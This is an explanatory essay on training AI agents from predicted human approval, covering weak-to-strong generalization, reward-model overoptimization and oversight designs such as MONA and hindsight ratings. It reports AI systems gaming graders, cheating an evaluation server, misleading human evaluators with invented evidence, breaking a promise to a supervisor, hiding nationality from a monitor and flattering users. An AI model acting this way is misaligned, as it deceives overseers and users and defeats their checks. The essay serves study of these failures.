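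*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student corrects its teacher when it can't copy the teacher's mistakes without getting other examples wrong. If each wrongly labeled example resembles many correctly labeled ones, and the student tends to give similar examples the same answer, then copying one mistake means disagreeing with many correct labels, which raises the training loss. The theorem also assumes that the teacher is right on more than half of the labeled examples in each true category.

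Their example is a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing more. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of the whole review does better, because a review that uses "incredible" sarcastically resembles other negative reviews.

If Hugh gives an 8 to a change that corrupts stored records, his correct ratings of many similar changes might offset the mistake, depending on which changes the predictor treats as similar. If it groups changes by what they do to stored records, his low ratings for plainly destructive changes will lower the predicted rating for this one. If it groups them by how the code looks and which tests they pass, the similar changes are other tidy ones that he also rated 8, so their ratings won't correct the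 mistake.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, get an exact result for a simple type of student that keeps the part of any signal it can represent and discards the rest. Its average squared error is

$$\text{student error}=A+\text{the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent}$$

where *A* is the error that remains even with correct labels. They give an example in which the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if *A* is 2 and the teacher's error has two parts, of size 1 and 4. A student that can represent only the small part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which beats the teacher. One that can represent only the large part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher.

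Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled examples, however many there are, can't always show which situation applies. Two situations can look identical, including every answer the teachers and students give, yet require opposite choices of teacher. Telling them apart requires correct labels, though sometimes only a few.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same split in another linear model: the student copies the teacher's error one-for-one in the directions the student has learned and suppresses it in the others. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which only the last layer is trained. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. In other cases,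 the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, limit the possible gain by how much student and teacher disagree:

$$\text{teacher error}-C\sqrt{D}\;\le\;\text{student error}\;\le\;\text{teacher error}+C\sqrt{D}$$

*D* measures how much the student and teacher disagree, and *C* is a constant. The student can be much better than its teacher only if *D* is large, but training on the teacher's labels makes *D* smaller. This fits the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw.

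Awano and Suzuki (2026) explicitly study reward models in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their two-layer networks, pretraining has already narrowed down where the relevant feature lies, and the weak teacher's scores help the student find it. They prove that this works with relatively little data, but only down to a minimum error that depends partly on the teacher's error.

Several of these proofs cover only models much simpler than a language model, but the results about similar neighbors and about disagreement can apply to language models. Together, the proofs suggest that a student filters out errors it can't easily represent or hasn't had time to learn. This is a problem for predicting approval, because a language model can easily represent "tidy code with passing tests" and therefore fit Hugh's mistake.

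### Filtering out the wrong labels

Developers could instead try to remove the mistaken ratings. Burns and colleagues tried this by keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right but stopped helping when about 70% to 80% were right.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a separate small network to estimate whether each weak label is correct. The network takes the supervisor's internal activity as input and is trained on a different dataset that has the same format and correct labels. They then train the student only on the labels with the highest estimates. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the selected labels were correct. The student with 14 billion parameters reached 87.1%, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct labels and 86.0% without this selection. Of eight supervisor-student pairings on these questions, five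 showed no significant difference from training on correct labels, and one did significantly better.

Filtering this well mostly turns the problem into the earlier one of training on correct labels for cases the rater can handle. But it would be hard to apply to Hugh, because the filter reads the supervisor's internal activity, and developers can't record a human rater's in this way. The filter also has to learn from examples where someone knows whether the supervisor was wrong. A filter trained on mistakes the company has already discovered may miss a kind nobody has noticed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that their filters got worse when the task format changed.

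### Reward models on other people's preferences

Most of these tests draw the training and test questions from the same source. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on a weaker model's labels for one preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, which differ in their prompts, response styles and annotators. The weaker models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 8 billion.

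Naive students averaged 1.0 percentage point below the ceiling on the dataset they were trained on and 6.4 points below it on the other datasets. Most of the 6.4-point loss comes from the change of dataset, because models trained on human labels from the first dataset also fell well short on the others. The supervisor's mistakes account for only about 1.2 points. Some of the loss from changing datasets may not be prediction error, since different groups of annotators can want different things.

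Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels replaces generally useful features in the student with ones specific to the training data. Their remedy, called anchoring, penalizes the student for moving away from its original state:

$$L=L_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\big[D(x,y_a)+D(x,y_b)\big],\qquad D(x,y)=\frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{0}\big\rVert^2$$

*L*_weak is the usual loss on the supervisor's labels for a prompt *x* with responses *y*ₐ and *y*_b. For each token *t* of a response, *h*ₜ is the student's last-layer activity, a list of *d* numbers, and *h*ₜ⁰ is the same list from a frozen copy of the model made before training. A larger λ keeps the student closer to that copy. Of the three values tested, the smallest worked best.

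The table shows how many percentage points each student scored above or below its supervisor after training on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

| Student | Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Naive | +1.71 | +1.46 | +4.80 |
| Llama | Confidence loss | −2.12 | +8.06 | +7.64 |
| Llama | Anchoring | +3.57 | +8.19 | +7.93 |
| Qwen | Naive | −3.06 | −0.04 | +0.17 |
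| Qwen | Confidence loss | −2.30 | −1.58 | +4.40 |
| Qwen | Anchoring | +0.33 | −2.61 | +4.69 |

Anchoring helped the Llama student on all three datasets. It helped the Qwen student on two, but on Anthropic Helpful it gave a worse result than naive training and left the student 2.61 points below a supervisor about a fifth of its size. Changing the anchor's strength or layer didn't fix this. The confidence loss, which had worked well on language tasks, was unreliable for these reward models.

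PGR is of little use here because the supervisors were often almost as accurate as the ceiling. One student had a PGR above 15 because the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling was so small. The experiments are therefore more informative about how predictors handle unfamiliar data than about how they handle a rater who misses a lot.

### Research by AI agents

The largest reported improvement on chat preferences came from AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters on weak labels from a supervisor with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

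*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes one of the agents' methods, which tries to estimate the supervisor's error directly and has a PGR of 0.78. The method prompts the untrained student to choose between the responses in each pair, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on that pair from the supervisor's confidence, the stability of the student's preference and whether the two agree. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's preference, so an unreliable label gets little weight. The student trains on the result, and the procedure repeats with its improved predictions.

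When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data, it improved accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects that its method of eliciting those preferences was too simple, since the model had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

On new tasks, the agents' most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's initial judgments, which were poor for code.

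The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But even the other agents used the test scores to decide what to try next, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The result on mathematics is better evidence, because the agents had developed the method on chat data.

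The server could give the agents a score only because it held the correct labels. Hugh's company could run the same search on changes whose effects it already knows. But for changes that nobody can judge, it couldn't tell a method that corrects Hugh's mistakes from one that copies them.

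## What happens when actions are chosen for their predicted approval

Most of the experiments so far tested a predictor on a fixed set of examples. Arthur, by contrast, might write a hundred versions of a software change and submit the one the predictor scores highest. Versions that the predictor overrates are more likely to be chosen than ones it underrates, so its mistakes no longer cancel out, and the submitted version tends to be worse than its score suggests.

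### The best of a hundred

Suppose each version's score *S* is the sum of its quality *Q* and its surface appeal *A*, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Arthur submits a version at random, its score equals its quality on average, because the average appeal is 0. If he submits the highest-scoring of 100 versions, its score averages about 3.5. Quality and appeal contribute equally to the score, so on average only about 1.8 of that is quality and the rest is appeal.

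Choosing still helps, because a random version has an average quality of 0. But the improvement is only half of what the scores suggest, and choosing by quality itself would have given 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of 0 is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(A)}\;s$$

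If appeal has a standard deviation of 2, quality makes up only a fifth of the winning score on average. Quality still tends to rise with the score, so comparing more versions doesn't make the winner worse on average.

That changes if extreme appeal is more common. Suppose appeal has the density 2/(π(1 + *a*²)²), which has the same average and standard deviation as before but much heavier tails, so an appeal above 4 is about a hundred times as likely.

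| Versions compared | Winner's score, normal appeal | Winner's quality, normal appeal | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

If appeal has heavy tails, a few of the 10,000 versions will have enormous appeal. One of these nearly always wins. Its score averages about 17, but its quality is close to that of a version picked at random. If quality had equally heavy tails, it would again make up half of the winning score.

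If appeal is unrelated to quality, choosing the version with the highest score may not help, but on average it does no worse than picking at random. It can do worse if whatever adds appeal also lowers quality. Suppose each version combines skill *T* and polish *P*, again independent standard normals. Each unit of polish adds three units of appeal but lowers quality by one unit, because Arthur spends time tidying code that it could have spent reading old records. Quality is then *T* − *P*, appeal is 3*P*, and the score is *T* + 2*P*. The best-scoring of 100 versions has an average score of 5.6 and an average quality of −1.1, compared with an average quality of 0 for a random pick. With 10,000 versions, the average quality falls to −1.7. In this model, choosing by score lowers quality whenever a unit of polish adds more than two units of appeal.

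### Overoptimization laws

Gao and colleagues tested this with real reward models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons. Then they chose answers by their proxy scores and recorded the gold model's scores for those answers.

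They chose answers in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. The distance from the initial model π₀ to the resulting way of answering π measures how hard each method has optimized:

$$K=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{K}$$

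Here *y* is an answer drawn from π. For best-of-*n*, *K* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 100 answers gives a *K* of about 3.6 and a *d* of about 1.9. The average gold score *R*, counted from the initial model's average, follows these laws:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α governs the gain from optimizing, and β governs how quickly that gain erodes. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first law, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Under the second law, the score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

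Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* law from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. Proxies trained on more comparisons also did better, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on *K* to prevent overoptimization, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

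The rule for normal appeal can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it predicts that quality always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also caution that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the laws may not hold for more capable models.

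Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the scaling law for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits this method when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain:

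$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, and *p* is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they do so slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log *M*) by about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, a law of this form fitted the gains very closely. But the theory assumes normally distributed gold scores, and it only gives an upper limit on what the best possible method could gain. It doesn't predict how far the gold score will fall if developers optimize too hard.

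The damage also depends on which answers the proxy gets wrong. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a wrong score barely affects reinforcement learning if the initial model almost never writes the answer, because each answer influences training in proportion to its probability. This protection weakens exponentially as training goes on. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, since training might otherwise get stuck on it instead of reaching a better one. The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt. In tests with real language models, accuracy measures based on this theory usually predicted the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly.

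### People who approved wrong answers

The gold scores in these experiments come from models and stand in for reported approval, so the laws describe predictor error but not rater error. If the gold rater overrated every change that corrupts old dates, as Hugh does, Arthur could submit only such changes and the gold score would show no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues call the omission of rater error the main limitation of their work.

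In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured rater error by comparing human judgments with known right answers. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

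For the questions, the researchers trained with two learned reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written about 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change in overall approval (points) |
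|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for question answering and 18.3 for programming, while accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, much as Arthur's change passes tests that contain only recent records. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often.

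### What the code showed

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the published code and concluded that the experiment was much less realistic than it had seemed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before passing them to the question-answering model. The remaining text usually contained too little information to answer the question. During this training, the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

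They fixed one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model. They switched to a language model that could read whole passages, gave the passage to the reward model as well, and prompted the language model to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward, and they saw no reward hacking. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing passage was therefore not enough on its own to cause the original decline.

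They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming setting, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the result.

Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often truncates long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long article. They consider intention a matter of degree and stand by the claim that their models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Their critics object that the paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing passages.

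People approved more wrong answers after training, and the re-examination doesn't change that. But in the question-answering experiments, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so making the argument more convincing was almost the only way for the model to increase its reward. Those experiments are therefore weak evidence about a predictor that sees everything the rater sees, and stronger evidence about one that sees only sixty lines of code when the fault involves old records. The programming result is probably better evidence about ordinary practice, because its reward resembled the way the evaluators checked programs.

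### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning can produce high-scoring behavior even if the model never learns how its outputs are scored. A more capable model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even if its developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell such a model from one that follows the developers.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one behavior and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model follows the grader, its behavior should switch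 between the two copies.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its work without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

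The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions leaned more towards the grader's supposed preference, although the trend was unclear on some of them. The balance changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership. Training a model to cheat on software tests also increased the shift towards the grader. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one set of short programming tasks. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

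The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the grader they described was an automatic code grader, not a predictor of human approval. If models treat an approval predictor in the same way, they have a reason to look for actions that it overrates. Best-of-*n* can select such actions only if they are among the *n* candidates.

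### Approval for the inner steps

Christiano responded to this kind of exploitation by proposing that Arthur's thinking be approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly, not because it helped find an action with a high rating. Hugh would disapprove of a step such as "look for changes whose faults the tests don't cover", so Arthur wouldn't take it. An action that wins Hugh's approval only because he misunderstands it would not earn what Christiano called "approval for approved reasons".

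This could rule out deliberate exploitation, but the best-of-100 example involves none. Hugh would probably approve of writing another version, scoring it and keeping the best one, and these steps are enough to favor versions that the predictor overrates. To prevent this, Hugh would have to know that selecting too strongly for a high score is risky and disapprove of it. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice quotes a related objection. An approval-directed agent might avoid maximizing a score because its overseer disapproves, but unless someone specifies what it does instead, its method may be much the same.

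An agent also can't choose every step by predicted approval, because predicting whether Hugh would approve of a calculation takes further calculations, and choosing each of those the same way would never end. Christiano accepted this and thought that simple rules could handle the lowest-level steps, if people chose the rules because they led to approved behavior. The predictor would still have to score the remaining inner steps and could get some of those wrong too.

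Ryan Carey raised another objection in a comment on Christiano's act-based agents. Christiano had argued that even a rough model of people leads to acceptable behavior. Carey thought this might be true of actions like the ones people take, but not of actions an agent finds by optimizing. An optimizer may find an extreme action that scores highly for reasons nobody foresaw.

Carey contrasted optimizing with *quantilizing*, which means picking at random from, say, the top 1% of a range of human-like actions. This makes any action at most a hundred times as likely as it was originally. If people would take a disastrous action one time in a million, the agent would take it at most one time in ten thousand. Best-of-100 has the same limit if its candidates come from that range. The limit no longer applies if Arthur searches through every possible change, or if training keeps altering how it writes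 candidates until they score well.

### Approval one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a related design in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards. Under MONA, each action *a* in a situation *s* maximizes only

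$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose Arthur writes the company's tests before it changes the software. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it could learn to leave old records out of the tests because this makes a later change more likely to pass. With MONA, the reward for the later change doesn't reinforce how Arthur wrote the tests, so it has no such incentive to leave the records out. This works even if the overseer wouldn't notice that they were missing.

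Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs often failed a better set of tests. After training with MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs.

In a second task, the model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from that summary alone. By design, the correct decision always matched nationality, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same facts more favorably for some applicants, and a monitor didn't catch it. Under MONA, nationality had no effect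 on its decisions. In a simple grid world, an agent trained in the ordinary way blocked a camera to collect its reward twice, and a MONA agent did not.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the approval score for a summary came from the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent went back to hiding information about nationality in the summary, because the fixed copy responded to it. This is a problem for Christiano's idea of letting Hugh judge with hindsight. Hugh would see the damaged records, but his approval would also reward earlier steps that helped produce a misleading result.

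Under MONA, an agent can still exploit an error within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but they note that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current action. Their experiments tested the step-by-step design but not the quality of learned approval, because none of them used a predictor trained on human ratings.

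Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. They advise making each step in future systems small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

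## What occasional human checks can and cannot correct

Developers usually keep training a predictor after its initial training. In Christiano's later design, a person rates a small random share of Arthur's actions after the predictor has scored them, and the predictor trains on the new ratings. These checks can reveal that the predictor's scores have drifted from the ratings people would give. Whether they also reveal a bad action depends on what the rater understands.

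### What a single check teaches

Suppose the predictor gives 9.5 to a tidy change that does nothing useful. Hugh can judge this change and rates it 3. Training on his rating lowers the score for this change and others that the predictor treats as similar. His reported approval matches his informed approval here, so the correction brings the predictor closer to both.

Hugh gives an 8 to the change that corrupts old dates. If the predictor gave it 9.5 for its tidiness, training on his check helps a little, because it lowers the score. But if the predictor correctly gave it a 1, training on the same check raises the score. Checks therefore move predicted approval towards reported approval, which brings it closer to informed approval only where the predictor's mistake is larger than the rater's.

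Current reward models make many mistakes larger than their raters'. For example, some reward jargon and vagueness that people mildly dislike, and human checks could correct that. The risk from checks grows as predictors improve, because a predictor that is more accurate than its rater gives more correct scores that the rater could mistakenly change.

### Ten mistaken ratings against a lead of 40 bits

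The posterior-odds formula shows how quickly this could happen. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that inductive bias strongly favors informed extrapolation, which starts 40 bits ahead of imitation, at odds of about a trillion to one. When Hugh checks a change that corrupts old dates, the informed rule gives his mistaken approval a probability of 0.05, and the imitating rule gives it 0.95. Each such rating costs the informed rule

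$$\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 4.25\ \text{bits}$$

so ten of them cost 42.5 bits and erase the lead. If Hugh checks one action in 1,000 and 2% of actions are of this kind, he gives one such rating for every 50,000 actions. Ten ratings take about 500,000 actions. By then Hugh has done 500 checks, and the other 490 may all have been right. They don't protect the informed rule, because both rules predicted them equally well.

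*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), an early demonstration of learning from comparisons, provides a precedent for the 0.05. It assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. With two options, this keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so no single comparison can count for more than 4.25 bits. The plain Bradley–Terry formula has no such limit. With Hugh's ratings as scores, each choice of the corrupting change over the dull one counts about 7 bits against the informed rule, and six such choices are enough.

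The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per mistaken rating (bits) | Mistaken ratings needed | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.25 | 10 | 500,000 |
| Informed rule starts 80 bits ahead | 4.25 | 19 | 950,000 |
| Hugh checks one action in 100 | 4.25 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% of actions are of this kind | 4.25 | 10 | 10 million |
| Informed rule expects the mistake 20% of the time | 2.25 | 18 | 900,000 |
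| Informed rule expects the mistake 50% of the time | 0.93 | 44 | 2.2 million |
| Informed rule predicts the mistake as well as the imitating rule does | 0 | No number is enough | Never |

Squaring the initial odds only doubles the time, and checking more often shortens it. If the imitating rule starts ahead, Hugh's checks can only increase its lead.

The last row is a possible solution, in which a predictor estimates informed approval and separately forecasts Hugh's mistakes. Training would fit the sum of the two to his ratings, and Arthur would choose actions by the first part alone. An ordinary reward model has only one output, which training fits directly to the rating. The two-part rule has to model Hugh as well as estimate what is good, so it's longer than the simple informed rule and starts with a smaller lead, if any. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies, because the ratings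 determine only the sum and not how to divide it.

A neural network doesn't update its odds in this way, and it might treat ten ratings out of 500 as noise. But ten could be enough, since a handful of new examples often changed how Clymer and colleagues' reward models behaved.

### Refreshing the predictor during training

Developers often repeat the cycle of collecting ratings of the current model's answers, retraining the reward model and using it to train the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

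After one round, the language model overoptimized so badly that its score from the simulated rater fell below zero once it had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same distance, and the learned scores were closer to the simulated rater's. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every method tried. Once a language model had overoptimized, it was also hard to correct with a better reward model, so restarting from the original model was safer.

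In this experiment, the simulated rater also defines what counts as good, so the rater cannot be wrong. Fresh ratings reduced the predictor's error but did not eliminate it.

Even that repair can fail if the new data only cover known problems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply to counseling patients. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but quality on a separate counseling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.4. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

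The team listed the habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and added about 15,000 comparisons in which the worse reply showed at least one of them. Software selected these pairs, so they were not new human ratings. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). When the team trained a language model with it, quality again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a similar problem: when developers rule out one strategy, an AI system will often pick the closest one still allowed.

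Fresh ratings can also introduce rater error. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it fits the measured preference for agreement, and more ratings of the same kind would not have corrected the sycophancy.

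OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. People compared new clips throughout training, but they couldn't judge depth from the picture. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see and let the raters judge the grasp.

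### Declining to rate

Raters could say when they can't judge an action. Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those comparisons out of the training data. Each time Hugh declined to rate a change that corrupts old dates, the informed rule would avoid a loss of 4.25 bits. If he declined to rate half of these changes, the rule's lead would last for about a million actions instead of 500,000.

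A refusal doesn't add to the lead because it contains no information about whether the change is good. Refusing also requires Hugh to notice that he can't judge the change. The corrupting change looked fine to him, so he had little reason to refuse.

Leaving out the refusals also keeps the predictor from learning which actions people found hard to judge. A related result suggests that it won't learn this from ordinary labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if training had included every annotator's label. Developers could instead record refusals and train a second output to predict them. A high prediction wouldn't show whether the action was good, but the company could use it to decide where to spend money on a better check.

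### Waiting for consequences

Suppose the company waits until someone opens an old record, and Hugh then rates the change 1. This rating favors the informed rule by 4.25 bits, as much as a mistaken 8 would count against it. The gain depends on the predictor's input not revealing beforehand which changes will get such a review. Otherwise, the predictor can learn to output informed approval for those changes and Hugh's first impression for the rest.

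*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings given with hindsight. Its main example is a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products, while a customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution has to ask about them. A language model playing the customer rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy in ordinary training, but in hindsight training it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

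The researchers also measured the true value of each decision. They scored a purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on its price. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell below zero. One assistant told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true value rose.

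Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants. Participants rated the assistant out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
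| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a check at the end of the conversation would not have revealed which assistant was misleading people. Training with hindsight in the shop also helped on other tasks. On general tests of hallucination, a model trained this way scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

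A language model simulated the outcomes in training, because letting real people make bad purchases would be slow and unethical. The simulation doesn't use what the assistant said, so the assistant can't improve its rating by making misleading claims. But the simulation can still be wrong. In the shop, the outcome depends on listed features. For Hugh's software, a simulation that left out the old date format would show the change working. Running the change on a restored backup would be a better test.

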